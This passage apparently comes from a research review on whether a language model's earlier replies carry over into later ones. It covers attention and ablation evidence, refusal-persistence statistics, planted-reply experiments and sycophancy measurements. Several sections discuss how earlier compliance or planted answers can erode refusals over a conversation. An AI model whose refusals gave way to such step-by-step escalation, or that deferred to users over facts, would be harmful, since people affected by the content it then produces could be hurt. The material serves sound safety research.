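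Function vectors are also less abstract than they first appeared. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared vectors for the same task taken from open-ended and multiple-choice examples and found them nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B was given the word "salty". A vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One taken from multiple-choice examples didn't promote "sweet" but raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the choices had been printed with brackets. The researchers also found other heads that represented the task similarly across formats, but vectors built from those heads usually affected the answer less.

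If compliance worked like this, earlier numbered lists of jokes might raise the chance of another numbered list as much as they raised the chance of the model granting another request. That would fit the priming account, which predicts that form matters. But a model that extracts a task from examples is also, in some sense, inferring what the user wants, which fits the instruction-following account. Finding a function vector for compliance would therefore not be enough to decide between the two accounts.

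### Conversational inertia

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, looked for signs that models imitate their own earlier replies. They studied agents, which act in steps and read the result of each action before choosing the next. They found that tokens in a new reply attended disproportionately to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, which appears as diagonal stripes on a map of attention. Induction heads would produce a similar stripe if successive replies followed the same layout. Wan and colleagues call the tendency to imitate earlier replies "conversational inertia" and measure it by the strength of the diagonal stripes.

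Attention to earlier replies grew steadily as the context became longer, while attention to the system prompt fell. Some growth is expected because a longer context contains more replies, but it also contains more user messages, and attention to those stayed about level.

To reduce inertia, Wan and colleagues trained models on pairs of actions. At each step, the model chose one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the last few rounds (a round is one message to the model and its reply). The training favoured the second action, on the assumption that it contained less imitation, so it needed no information about which action was better. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

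loss = −log σ(β log [π(short) / π₀(short)] − β log [π(long) / π₀(long)])

Here π(short) is the probability that the model in training gives to the action chosen with the short history, and π(long) is the probability it gives to the action chosen with the long history. The π₀ terms are the same probabilities under the original model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. All four probabilities are calculated with the short history as context. The loss falls as the model favours the short-history action over the long-history one more strongly than the original model did.

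In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, this training reduced diagonal attention by 11%. Attention to earlier replies as a whole fell by less, so a general drop in attention to those replies does not fully explain the reduction.

A simpler remedy is to clip the context. Once the history reaches 12 rounds, the software deletes all but the latest round and lets the history grow again. The table gives average scores over eight tasks, including mazes, online shopping, household chores described in text, and word games.

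| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Clipping beat the full history in all three models. It also beat a sliding window of six rounds, although only slightly in Llama. The clipped history and the window have about the same average length, so a shorter context does not explain clipping's advantage over the window. However, clipping deletes the environment's messages as well as the model's replies, so the gain might not come from reduced imitation.

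A maze experiment gives more direct evidence of imitation. Wan and colleagues started agents from the same position with one of two invented histories, either four sensible moves or four that went back and forth. Agents given the bad history explored worse. With a six-round window, they scored 3.1, compared with 32.8 when the history was clipped. The invented moves soon dropped out of the window, but by then the agent had apparently added similar moves of its own. Earlier actions affected later ones, but the agent might have repeated them either because they resembled its next action or because it took them for good examples.

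None of this evidence measures refusal. An agent stuck in a maze repeats an action it was always free to take, whereas safety erosion involves an answer the model would normally withhold. The attention figures are also coarse, because Wan and colleagues averaged all the heads in the final layer. They report a similar trend in other layers, but an average can hide the few heads that do the copying, and Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in the early and middle layers. Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that diagonal attention causes the poor performance.

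### Why switching heads off is better evidence

An attention map shows how a head distributes its weights across tokens, but later computation may make little use of what the head collects from them. Heads often attend heavily to unimportant tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text. Kadem and Zheng review experiments from 2019 in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the model's predictions. In other experiments, researchers removed heads with high average attention and saw little effect, while some less conspicuous heads were essential.

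Probes, which are simple classifiers or directions used to read a property from hidden states, have a similar weakness. As the model begins its second reply, a probe might detect whether the first reply granted the request. This would be unsurprising because the first reply is in the context, and it would not show that this information affects what the model writes next.

Researchers test a head's influence directly by switching it off, which they call ablation. They replace its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure how the model's answers change. They usually compare the result with the effect of switching off random heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores from its random set to keep out strong copying heads.

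Ablation can mislead too. Other heads may compensate for the missing one, making it look unimportant, and replacing a head's output can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. A head may also have several functions, as the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads illustrates.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, addressed part of this problem by adjusting all of a model's heads together. They left the model's weights unchanged and gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They then optimised the gates so that the model did well on a task, once with a slight pressure to open the gates and once with a slight pressure to close them. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, interferes with it if the gate stays closed despite the pressure to open, and makes little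 difference if the gate simply follows the pressure.

Nam and colleagues also used gates to test whether models follow examples and instructions with the same heads. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct six word tasks, each presented either as ten examples or as a written instruction with one example. Using five of the tasks, they set the gates to preserve performance on one form and destroy it on the other, then tested the gates on the sixth. When the task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to disable instruction-following reduced accuracy on instructions from 98% to 0%, but accuracy on examples only from 98% to 92%. The opposite gates reduced accuracy on examples from 98% to 0%, but also reduced accuracy on instructions from 98% to 21%.

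The separation was incomplete and varied by task. When the gates disabled example-following, performance on instructions held up in three of the six tasks. When they disabled instruction-following, performance on examples held up in four. Nam and colleagues conclude that the two abilities "may be separable", though they state this more firmly in their abstract. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) also describes a partial overlap, in which the heads that matter for instructions are more useful for examples than the heads that matter for examples are for instructions.

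The same method could test explanations of compliance. If closing the gates on example-following heads removed the influence of an earlier answer, but the model still followed instructions normally, the instruction-following account would look less likely. Nam and colleagues tested only word tasks, so this experiment has yet to be done.

### Removing the model's own replies

Researchers can also test the influence of earlier replies without examining the model's internals, by removing or summarizing the replies and keeping the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply, a model acting as judge often rated the new answers as good as or better than those based on the full conversation. Replacing replies with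 an empty placeholder lowered quality modestly in the main test.

Huang and colleagues also found cases of what they call "context pollution", in which errors or habits of style spread from one reply to the next. In one case, a user asked for code that grouped data using one method, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

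Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a larger test with five models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In each conversation, the user revealed a task over several messages. The researchers replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but many individual results changed. On tasks graded pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It helped on tasks that involved calling software functions and hurt on coding tasks, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

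Length did not explain the result. In a subset of 264 conversations, a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original reply's length raised it by 0.068.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most individual replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements could have come from rerunning the model, so the researchers also reran 40 conversations on one model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the edits. The edited versions still scored 0.085 higher on average.

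The benefit of replacing an earlier reply had almost no correlation with that reply's distance from the final request (−0.005). If priming were the cause, recent replies should matter more. This is only indirect evidence against priming, because Li and colleagues measured whether the final answer was correct, not whether it resembled the earlier reply.

In Qwen3-14B, replacing some earlier replies improved the score, while replacing others made no difference. The amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish the two groups. Blocking all later text from attending to the reply did distinguish them in the main test, but only for function calls, one of the three kinds of task examined. Strong attention to an earlier answer is therefore a poor guide to whether that answer affects the next one.

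## Does one answer cause the next, or do similar questions draw similar answers?

Another way to look for carry-over is to count how often one refusal follows another. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) found that a model was far more likely to refuse if it had just refused than if it had just complied. They attribute the difference to the conversation's history. But they also arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before, and similar questions tend to get similar answers even without carry-over.

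### The conversation as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Simhi and colleagues treat each answer as one of two states, refusal or compliance. They count how often each state follows each other state or itself, and use the counts to estimate a transition matrix, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state. If 180 of a model's 200 refusals were followed by another refusal, the estimated probability of a refusal after a refusal is 180/200, or 0.90.

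This is the matrix for one of their two refusal datasets, SORRY-Bench, averaged over three open models:

| Previous answer | Next answer refuses | Next answer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Complied | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, here the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(refuses | refused) + P(complies | complied) = 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57

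If the previous answer gave no information about the next, the model would refuse with the same probability p after either kind of answer. Both rows would then be the same, and the trace would be p + (1 − p) = 1. A trace above 1 means that answers of the same kind cluster. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the model never changes state. Simhi and colleagues interpret a trace above 1 as evidence of carry-over.

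Subtracting 1 from the trace of the transition matrix gives the compliance rate after complying minus the rate after refusing. On SORRY-Bench, models complied 67% of the time after complying and 10% of the time after refusing, a gap of 57 percentage points. This gap doesn't isolate carry-over, because the wording of the requests also varies.

### What Simhi and colleagues found

For each model and dataset, the researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 rounds. They ordered the questions by starting from a random one and repeatedly adding the most similar unused question, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. Each conversation used a run of consecutive questions from this sequence. The first round was a demonstration, which in the refusal datasets paired an objectionable question with the reply "I refuse to answer that question." Every conversation in those datasets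 therefore began with a refusal that the model had not generated, and there was no comparison group without one.

They also studied hallucination, which here means any wrong answer to a factual question, and sycophancy, which means deferring to the user over the facts. In one sycophancy dataset, the user gives the right answer but says they are bad at the subject, and in the other, the user gives a wrong answer and claims expertise. The table shows averages over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The angle measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of answer internally.

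| Behaviour and dataset | Trace, similar questions together | Trace, shuffled | Angle, similar questions together | Angle, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 51.9° | 52.9° |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 42.3° | 41.1° |
| Sycophancy, user right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 21.6° | 21.1° |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 24.8° | 25.9° |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 10.9° | 9.6° |
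| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 11.1° | 11.1° |

When similar questions were grouped together, the mean trace was 1.31, and the refusal dataset had the highest values. Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models on the other four datasets, where the trace ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. They left refusal out because filters outside these models can also block a request. The largest effect in the study, on refusal, was therefore measured only in open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

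### Similar questions as a common cause

A high trace can arise with no carry-over at all. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of questions about burglary and about lost keys. The model refuses 90% of the burglary questions and 10% of the others, whatever it answered before, and consecutive questions share a topic. Nine in ten refusals come from burglary questions, so after a refusal there is a 90% chance that the next question is about burglary too. The probability that the model refuses it is:

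0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

By the same reasoning, compliance follows compliance 82% of the time, which makes the trace 1.64. This is higher than either refusal figure in the study, although no answer has influenced any other. If the questions come in random order, the last topic no longer predicts the next, so the model refuses half the time after either kind of answer and the trace falls to 1.

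Economists have long faced the same problem. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, either because unemployment harms their prospects or because they differed from other people all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first case true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. He illustrates the difference with urns of red and black balls:

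- If each person's urn has a different mix and people put back every ball they draw, a red draw predicts another red draw because it suggests that the urn is mostly red. Drawing the ball changes nothing.
- If each red draw adds more red balls to the urn, one red draw helps to cause the next. This is true state dependence.
- If chance replaces some of the balls after every draw, whatever its colour, recent draws predict the next one better than old draws do. Still, no draw affects another.

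The last urn most closely matches a series of questions ordered by similarity. A red ball stands for a refusal, and the urn's contents stand for the topic, which changes gradually regardless of how the model answers. True and spurious dependence can also occur together. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment seemed to make later employment more likely, but methods that controlled poorly for differences between the women greatly overstated the effect.

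The example with two topics follows a general formula. Let r be the overall refusal rate. If consecutive questions always share a topic and there is no carry-over, then:

trace − 1 = (variance of the refusal rate across topics) / [r(1 − r)]

Burglary and lost keys give a variance of 0.16 and an overall rate of 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Matching the SORRY-Bench result does not require an extreme spread of topics. Suppose that 70% of questions come from topics the model refuses 95% of the time, and 30% from topics it refuses 22% of the time. The model then refuses 88% of the time after a refusal and complies 69% of the time after complying, for a trace of 1.57. The reported figures were 90% and 67%.

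Refusal varies greatly by topic in the real dataset. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested 56 models on 440 requests in 44 categories. On average, the models granted only about 9% to 11% of requests in the three most refused categories, which include harassment, while most readily gave legal advice. Consecutive questions in the conversations did not always share a category, so topic need not account for the whole trace. But they may often have shared much more than a category, because the dataset also contains 20 rewordings of each request, including slang, technical language and translations. At least one question that Simhi and colleagues print appears to be a technical rewording, so their ordering probably placed some versions of the same request side by side.

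The style of a request could have a similar effect. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B granted 22% of the plain requests but 60% of the same requests rewritten as logical appeals. Grouping requests by style would therefore also group them by how likely the model was to grant them.

The other dataset also contains near-duplicates. For *Do-Not-Answer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write risky questions and question templates, then filled in the templates with names, religions, organisations and other details. They collected 939 questions in all and found that the kind of answer depended strongly on the kind of risk. For example, commercial models consistently refused to help with illegal activities, while all six models tended to answer medical and legal questions with general advice and a disclaimer.

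Those disclaimers may have affected the results, because Simhi and colleagues detected refusals by searching for key phrases. Their list includes "I'm sorry", "cannot", "don't" and "do not", so a helpful answer about a medicine would count as a refusal if it included the warning "do not exceed the dose". Random errors of this kind would pull the trace towards 1, but errors concentrated in certain topics could push it up. Simhi and colleagues checked 900 answers by hand and found an average error rate of 6.5% across all three behaviours. Xie and colleagues compared a different keyword method with human labels, and it scored 37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. A small language model trained for the task scored 81.

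### Why shuffling does not settle the question

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the trace for refusal fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. But if similar questions draw similar answers, the trace would fall for a simpler reason, because shuffling separates those questions. The priming account also predicts a fall, because an earlier answer should have less influence on a later one that resembles it less.

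The results after shuffling are more informative, because neighbouring questions no longer share a topic except by chance. A trace above 1 therefore suggests that something in the conversation affected the answers. For refusal, the gap falls from 57 points to 9 on one dataset and from 59 to 4 on the other, and the results varied between the three models by about as much as the remaining gaps. For factual errors, almost no effect remains, with traces of 1.00 and 1.01. These figures suggest at most a small carry-over between unrelated questions. The effect could still be larger between related questions, which are the kind a user asks when escalating step by step.

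Simhi and colleagues also measured how much the probability of a refusal changes if the answer two or three rounds earlier was a refusal rather than compliance, given that all the answers since then were refusals. The most recent answer made the largest difference, but the earlier ones still had some effect, which they interpret as the influence of a longer history.

The example with burglary and lost keys gives the same pattern without any carry-over. If the topic stays the same throughout, changing the last answer from compliance to refusal raises the probability of another refusal by 64 percentage points. Changing the second-to-last answer raises it by 39 points, and changing the third-to-last raises it by 8. Each earlier refusal is further evidence that the topic is burglary, but it adds less when later refusals have already made that likely.

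In another test, they alternated questions on two topics. The results resembled those from shuffled conversations, which they take as a sign that the preceding round matters most. Again, a common cause would produce the same result, because neighbouring questions no longer match. However, conversations like these could help separate the explanations. If topic is responsible, an answer should resemble the one two rounds back, which was on the same topic, more than the one just before it. If the most recent answer has the strongest influence whatever its topic, an answer should resemble the one just before it more.

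### Holding the question fixed

Simhi and colleagues address the common-cause objection more directly by comparing the model's answers to the same question after a refusal and after compliance. To get enough questions that appeared in several conversations, they cut each dataset to 200 questions before ordering it. They ran this test only on Llama 3.1.

They report that the results are consistent with their main findings, but the effect is much smaller. They give the two probabilities of staying in the same state without adding them up. For SORRY-Bench, these are 72.55% and 44.44%, which give a trace of about 1.17. For Do-Not-Answer, they are 88.39% and 16.96%, which give about 1.05. (Judging by the main results, the labels on the two probabilities may have been swapped, but this does not change the sums.)

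With the question held fixed, an earlier refusal raised the refusal rate by about 17 percentage points on one dataset and 5 on the other, compared with 57 and 59 in the main analysis. The comparison is rough because the larger figures are averages over three models and used more questions, but it suggests that most of the original gap came from differences between the questions.

The selection of questions could have biased the result in either direction. The test included a question only if the model had sometimes refused and sometimes complied just before it. Such questions may often lie near the boundary of what the model will do, where context has the most influence, so the effect on an average question could be smaller. But a set of only 200 questions contains fewer close matches, and an earlier answer may have less influence when the questions are less alike.

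The researchers also did not assign the earlier answer at random. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the same text would produce the same answer. If the model refused just before the test question in one conversation and complied in another, something earlier in the text must have differed, and that difference was still in the context when the model answered the test question.

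Suppose one user asks several questions about burglary and another asks about lost keys. Both then ask how to open a locked door, and the model refuses the first user but answers the second. If both next ask how to open a locked window, the model may again refuse only the first user. Its refusal about the door may have contributed, but the burglary questions alone could have caused both refusals.

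Llama's answers to repeated questions also make a very large effect of context less plausible. When similar questions were grouped together, only 9.74% of the repeated SORRY-Bench questions and 16.44% of the repeated Do-Not-Answer questions received both a refusal and a compliant answer. If the previous answer could change the refusal rate by nearly 60 percentage points, mixed answers should be more common. However, many of the repeated questions may have followed much the same text each time, which would hide some of the variation. After shuffling, the shares were similar, at 7.67% and 17.38%.

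The mixed answers show that context sometimes changes whether a model refuses, but not that the earlier answer causes the change. Researchers can test this more directly by choosing what comes before the test request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found that first refusing a larger request made four of nine commercial models more likely to grant a smaller one and three less likely.

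### Is there a geometric trap?

Simhi and colleagues support their interpretation by measuring the model's hidden states. They record the hidden state at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the model's layers. They then average these states separately for refusals and compliant answers, and measure the angle between the two averages. A larger angle means that the model represents the two kinds of answer more differently.

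The angle tends to be larger where the trace is higher, with a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", in which the gap between the two kinds of hidden state helps keep the model in its current state.

The correlation is across datasets, however, while the trap is supposed to operate within a conversation. Refusal has a larger angle and a higher trace than hallucination, but these two differences may have separate causes. Refusals often begin with stock phrases and correct answers to trivia questions do not, which could explain the difference in angle. Whether a model refuses may also depend more on the topic than whether it gets a trivia question wrong, which could explain the difference in trace.

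Simhi and colleagues' averages for each dataset suggest that the correlation depends mostly on differences between the three behaviours. Within each behaviour, the dataset with the higher trace has the smaller angle, which is the opposite of the expected relationship. This is only weak evidence that the relationship is reversed within behaviours, because the difference in trace is large only for sycophancy.

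Shuffling the questions provides a stronger argument against the trap. On SORRY-Bench, the average angle was 51.9° with similar questions together and 52.9° after shuffling, but the trace, which measures persistence, fell from 1.57 to 1.09. If a wide angle were enough to hold the model in one state, the persistence should have remained. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that it largely disappears while the separation remains, and they suggest that an incoherent context weakens the influence of earlier hidden states. In that case, the angle alone does not explain the persistence, and the order of the questions must matter too.

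They also estimated how far a model's hidden state rotates when the model switches from refusing to complying or the reverse, as a fraction of the angle between the averages. The mean over all datasets was 0.77. They interpret this as a sign that the hidden state keeps a trace of its earlier position, but a common cause could also explain it. When a model treats two similar questions differently, both are probably borderline cases, with hidden states somewhere between the averages. In shuffled conversations, a switch is more often between a clear refusal and clear compliance, and the rotation for refusal was almost complete, at 0.97 to 1.01. However, the rotation for refusal was already 0.94 on SORRY-Bench with similar questions together, even though that dataset had one of the highest traces.

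"Trap" would be a strong word even if carry-over produced the whole trace. On SORRY-Bench, the model refused 33% of the time after complying, so a run of compliant answers would last about three rounds on average. A run of refusals would last about ten. Under the Markov model, an answer's influence falls to 57% of its previous level each round and drops below 1% after nine rounds.

Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not strictly demonstrate causality and that their conversations are artificial. Researchers could test whether the hidden states trap the model by altering them during one answer, keeping the user's questions the same, and checking whether the next answer changes.

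## What happens when researchers set the earlier answers themselves?

When a model chooses its own answers, a refusal partly reflects the question it was asked, and neighbouring questions are often alike, so consecutive refusals may partly reflect similar questions. Researchers can separate the earlier answer from its question by planting the answer, which means writing it themselves and placing it in the model's turn. A planted reply occupies the same place in the model's context as one the model generated.

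In the party example, a researcher could toss a coin to decide whether to answer the request for parking jokes with jokes or a polite refusal, and then ask for the divorce jokes. The topic could not explain a match between the two answers, because the first was chosen at random.

The earlier request has to stay the same too. If the researcher inserted compliance after a harmless request and refusal after a cruel one, a difference in the final answers could come from either the requests or the replies.

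Planting answers also doesn't show how an earlier answer influences later ones. A planted set of jokes resembles the jokes to come, sets a voice, and suggests that such jokes are acceptable, so all three accounts predict an effect. An implausible planted answer may also not affect the model the way a real one would. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated text, the model once apologised to the user because its earlier replies "were unrelated garbage text".

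### Histories of mostly "yes" or mostly "no"

The largest experiment with planted answers concerns models that judge many items in one conversation, which costs less than starting a new conversation for each. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models whether pieces of code were ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate, and whether meals were healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. These earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or balanced between the two. The models judged each item ten times under each condition, for a total of 84,088 calls.

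Temkit measured the influence of a history with a bias score:

score = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | no history)

The target answer is "no" after a mostly-"no" or balanced history, and "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history. If models repeat the answers in their history, the score should be positive after both lopsided histories.

The history clearly affected the models' answers. In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it usually gave without a history. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the larger ones had average scores closer to zero (−0.038 for GPT-5.2, for example, compared with −0.120 for GPT-4.1 Nano). Google's two models showed the reverse, though Temkit had much less data on them.

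The direction of the change is much less clear. After mostly-"no" histories, the average score was −0.113, which by the formula means that "no" became 11.3 percentage points less common. Temkit describes the same figure as a push towards "no", which would be correct only if the score measured the change in "yes" answers throughout. The two readings give opposite results for two of the three histories.

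| Earlier answers | Average score | Change in "yes", by the formula | Change in "yes", by Temkit's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

The experiment supports priming if Temkit's description is right, but not if the formula is. By the description, "yes" was about 15 points more common after a mostly-"yes" history than after a balanced one, and about 1 point less common after a mostly-"no" history, both in the direction priming predicts. By the formula, "yes" was about 5 points less common after a mostly-"yes" history than after a balanced one, and about 1 point more common after a mostly-"no" history, so the models moved slightly away from the majority answer.

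### Which reading is right?

Several other results in the paper support the formula. In a follow-up on code reviews, Temkit recorded the probability GPT-4.1 Nano gave to "Yes" as the first token of its answer. The average was 0.13 without a history and rose after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories. Llama 3.2 3B started at 0.14 and showed the same pattern.

On the same code reviews, the average score after 50 balanced judgments was −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama. If "yes" started at only 13% or 14% of answers, it could not have fallen by 30 or 45 points, but "no" easily could have. This assumes that the first-token probabilities roughly match the answers the models went on to give.

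An appendix also lists raw counts for five forum comments, including an angry demand for a refund. GPT-4.1 Nano judged each one inappropriate ten times out of ten without a history, and appropriate ten times out of ten after ten mostly-"no" judgments. Temkit scores each comment −1.00, as the formula requires. These five had the largest shifts among the ambiguous comments, so they show how Temkit calculated the score but not how a typical comment shifted.

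In one analysis, Temkit uses the formula's reading and treats negative scores as resistance to the history. The average score was −0.116 for items whose expected answer went against the history. Temkit explains this as the model staying close to its own view. But the score measures the change from the answer the model gives without a history, so a model that kept its view would score zero.

The numbers therefore suggest that models answer "no" less often after a mostly-"no" history, but the abstract and main text rely on the opposite interpretation. Temkit has released the individual responses in a public repository, chutapp's *AMEL*, so counting the "no" answers under each history would show which interpretation is right for the whole set of models. The summary posted there reports a shift towards the prevailing answer but doesn't give these counts. Without them, the study provides good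 evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones, but none that models repeat their answers.

If the formula is right, the earlier items may explain part of the result, rather than the answers to them. The planted answers were accurate, so a history of mostly "no" answers consisted mainly of bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals, and a mediocre item may look better after a run of terrible ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the items from the effect of the answers because the two always changed together. Planting wrong answers after some of the items would separate their effects.

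Contrast with bad items does not explain why "yes" answers would also become more common after good ones. To test whether any earlier text would cause the shift, Temkit planted 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The score was then only −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, not reliably different from zero, and −0.18 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore depended on the earlier turns being judgments. Temkit attributes this to the judgments' polarity, meaning the prevailing answer, but the judgments in this comparison were half "yes" and half "no".

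### Why borderline questions move most

On either reading, a history had the most influence on items where the model's answers were least consistent without one. Temkit sorted the items by how evenly a model's ten answers split without a history. The average score was −0.041 for items that always got the same answer and −0.135 for those with the most even split.

Any influence that multiplies the odds by a fixed amount would produce this pattern. Suppose that earlier compliance raises the chance that a model grants some request from 20% to 30%. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.43, which is a factor of 1.71:

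(0.30 / 0.70) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80) = 1.71

The same factor would raise the rate at which the model grants a request from 50% to 63%, a rise of 13 points, but from 1% to only 1.7%. The influence is equally strong in all three cases, but when measured in percentage points it looks strong in the middle of the scale and negligible at the end.

Larger shifts on borderline questions are therefore not specific evidence of priming, since a drifting persona or a new interpretation of what the user wants could also multiply the odds of compliance. The arithmetic is more useful for judging danger, because a ten-point rise on borderline requests does not imply a ten-point rise on requests that the model reliably refuses. Raising compliance from 1% to 30% would require multiplying the odds by about 42.

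### Keeping the user's messages fixed

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) came closer to the ideal design by changing the model's replies while keeping the user's messages the same. In each conversation, a user asks a question about a short video, such as which object in it they are thinking of, then gives clues one at a time. The model replies after each clue, but only its last reply counts. The video frames stay in the context throughout.

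Spreading out the clues reduced average accuracy across 18 models to 75.2% of what it was when the question and all the clues came in one paragraph. Putting the clues in a single list reduced it only to 97.0%. To find out how much of the loss came from the models' own replies, Suresh and colleagues edited the replies in 3,218 conversations for each of six models and had the models write their final answers again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

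| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Each reply "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
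| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

Planting a wrong answer lowered scores by between 2.2 points (GPT-4.1) and 28.9 points (Qwen3-VL-8B). The gap between the last two columns measures carry-over more directly, because the video and the user's messages were the same in both and only the planted answer differed. That gap was 77 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 13 for GPT-4.1, and a common cause cannot produce these gaps.

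In the video study, though, the answer itself carried over. The user is still asking about the same object at the end, so a model that trusts its earlier reply only has to repeat it. If a user gets jokes about parking and then asks for jokes about a divorce, the model needs new jokes and has to decide again whether to write them. The video study shows that models rely on what they appear to have said before, but not that granting one request leads them to grant a different one.

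Suresh and colleagues also found that this reliance partly replaced use of the video. They greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events and, for comparison, an equal number of other frames. When the question and all the clues were in one paragraph, greying out the relevant frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than greying out the others. When the clues were spread over several turns, the difference was only 5.7 points. It rose back to 13.7 points when the researchers deleted the earlier replies.

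In the "Noted." column, the most interesting one for priming, that single word replaced every earlier reply. This helped four of the six models and made no clear difference to LLaVA-Video-7B. But Kimi-VL-A3B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, because it also answered the last clue with "Noted." in 2,126 of the 3,218 conversations. The word contains no information about the video, so the model was copying the form of the earlier replies rather than relying on an earlier conclusion.

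An induction head would do this, but the model could also have inferred that the user wanted clues acknowledged and would ask for the answer later. The last message was just one more clue, and the reply to every earlier clue had been "Noted." Repeating the question with the last clue would test this explanation, since the user would then be plainly asking for an answer.

### Errors that spread through ordinary conversations

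The video conversations were artificial, but Huang and colleagues also looked for similar effects in real ones. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flag those that repeated a mistake or habit from an earlier reply. It flagged 14.3% of them. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user had since asked for something different. Reusing faulty code and repeating false facts were nearly as common.

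For each of the 96 flagged replies in these three groups, Huang and colleagues then replaced all the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, either encyclopedia passages or random code. When GPT-5.2 answered again, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new replies. They conclude that the content of the earlier replies, not merely the amount of text, causes the problem.

The result of 96 out of 96 probably overstates the effect of the earlier replies. The researchers chose these replies because they contained errors, and some would have come out right on a second attempt even with the original history, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. The judge also looked for errors that matched an earlier reply, and a bug in clustering code can't match an earlier reply that is now about an unrelated subject.

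Another of their tests avoids the second problem because its answers are scored as right or wrong. In this test, a user reveals a school maths question piece by piece. Leaving out the model's earlier replies restored part of the accuracy that models lose in this format. In some conversations, the model had invented a detail early on and then treated it as part of the question.

### Telling the model that the earlier answer is wrong

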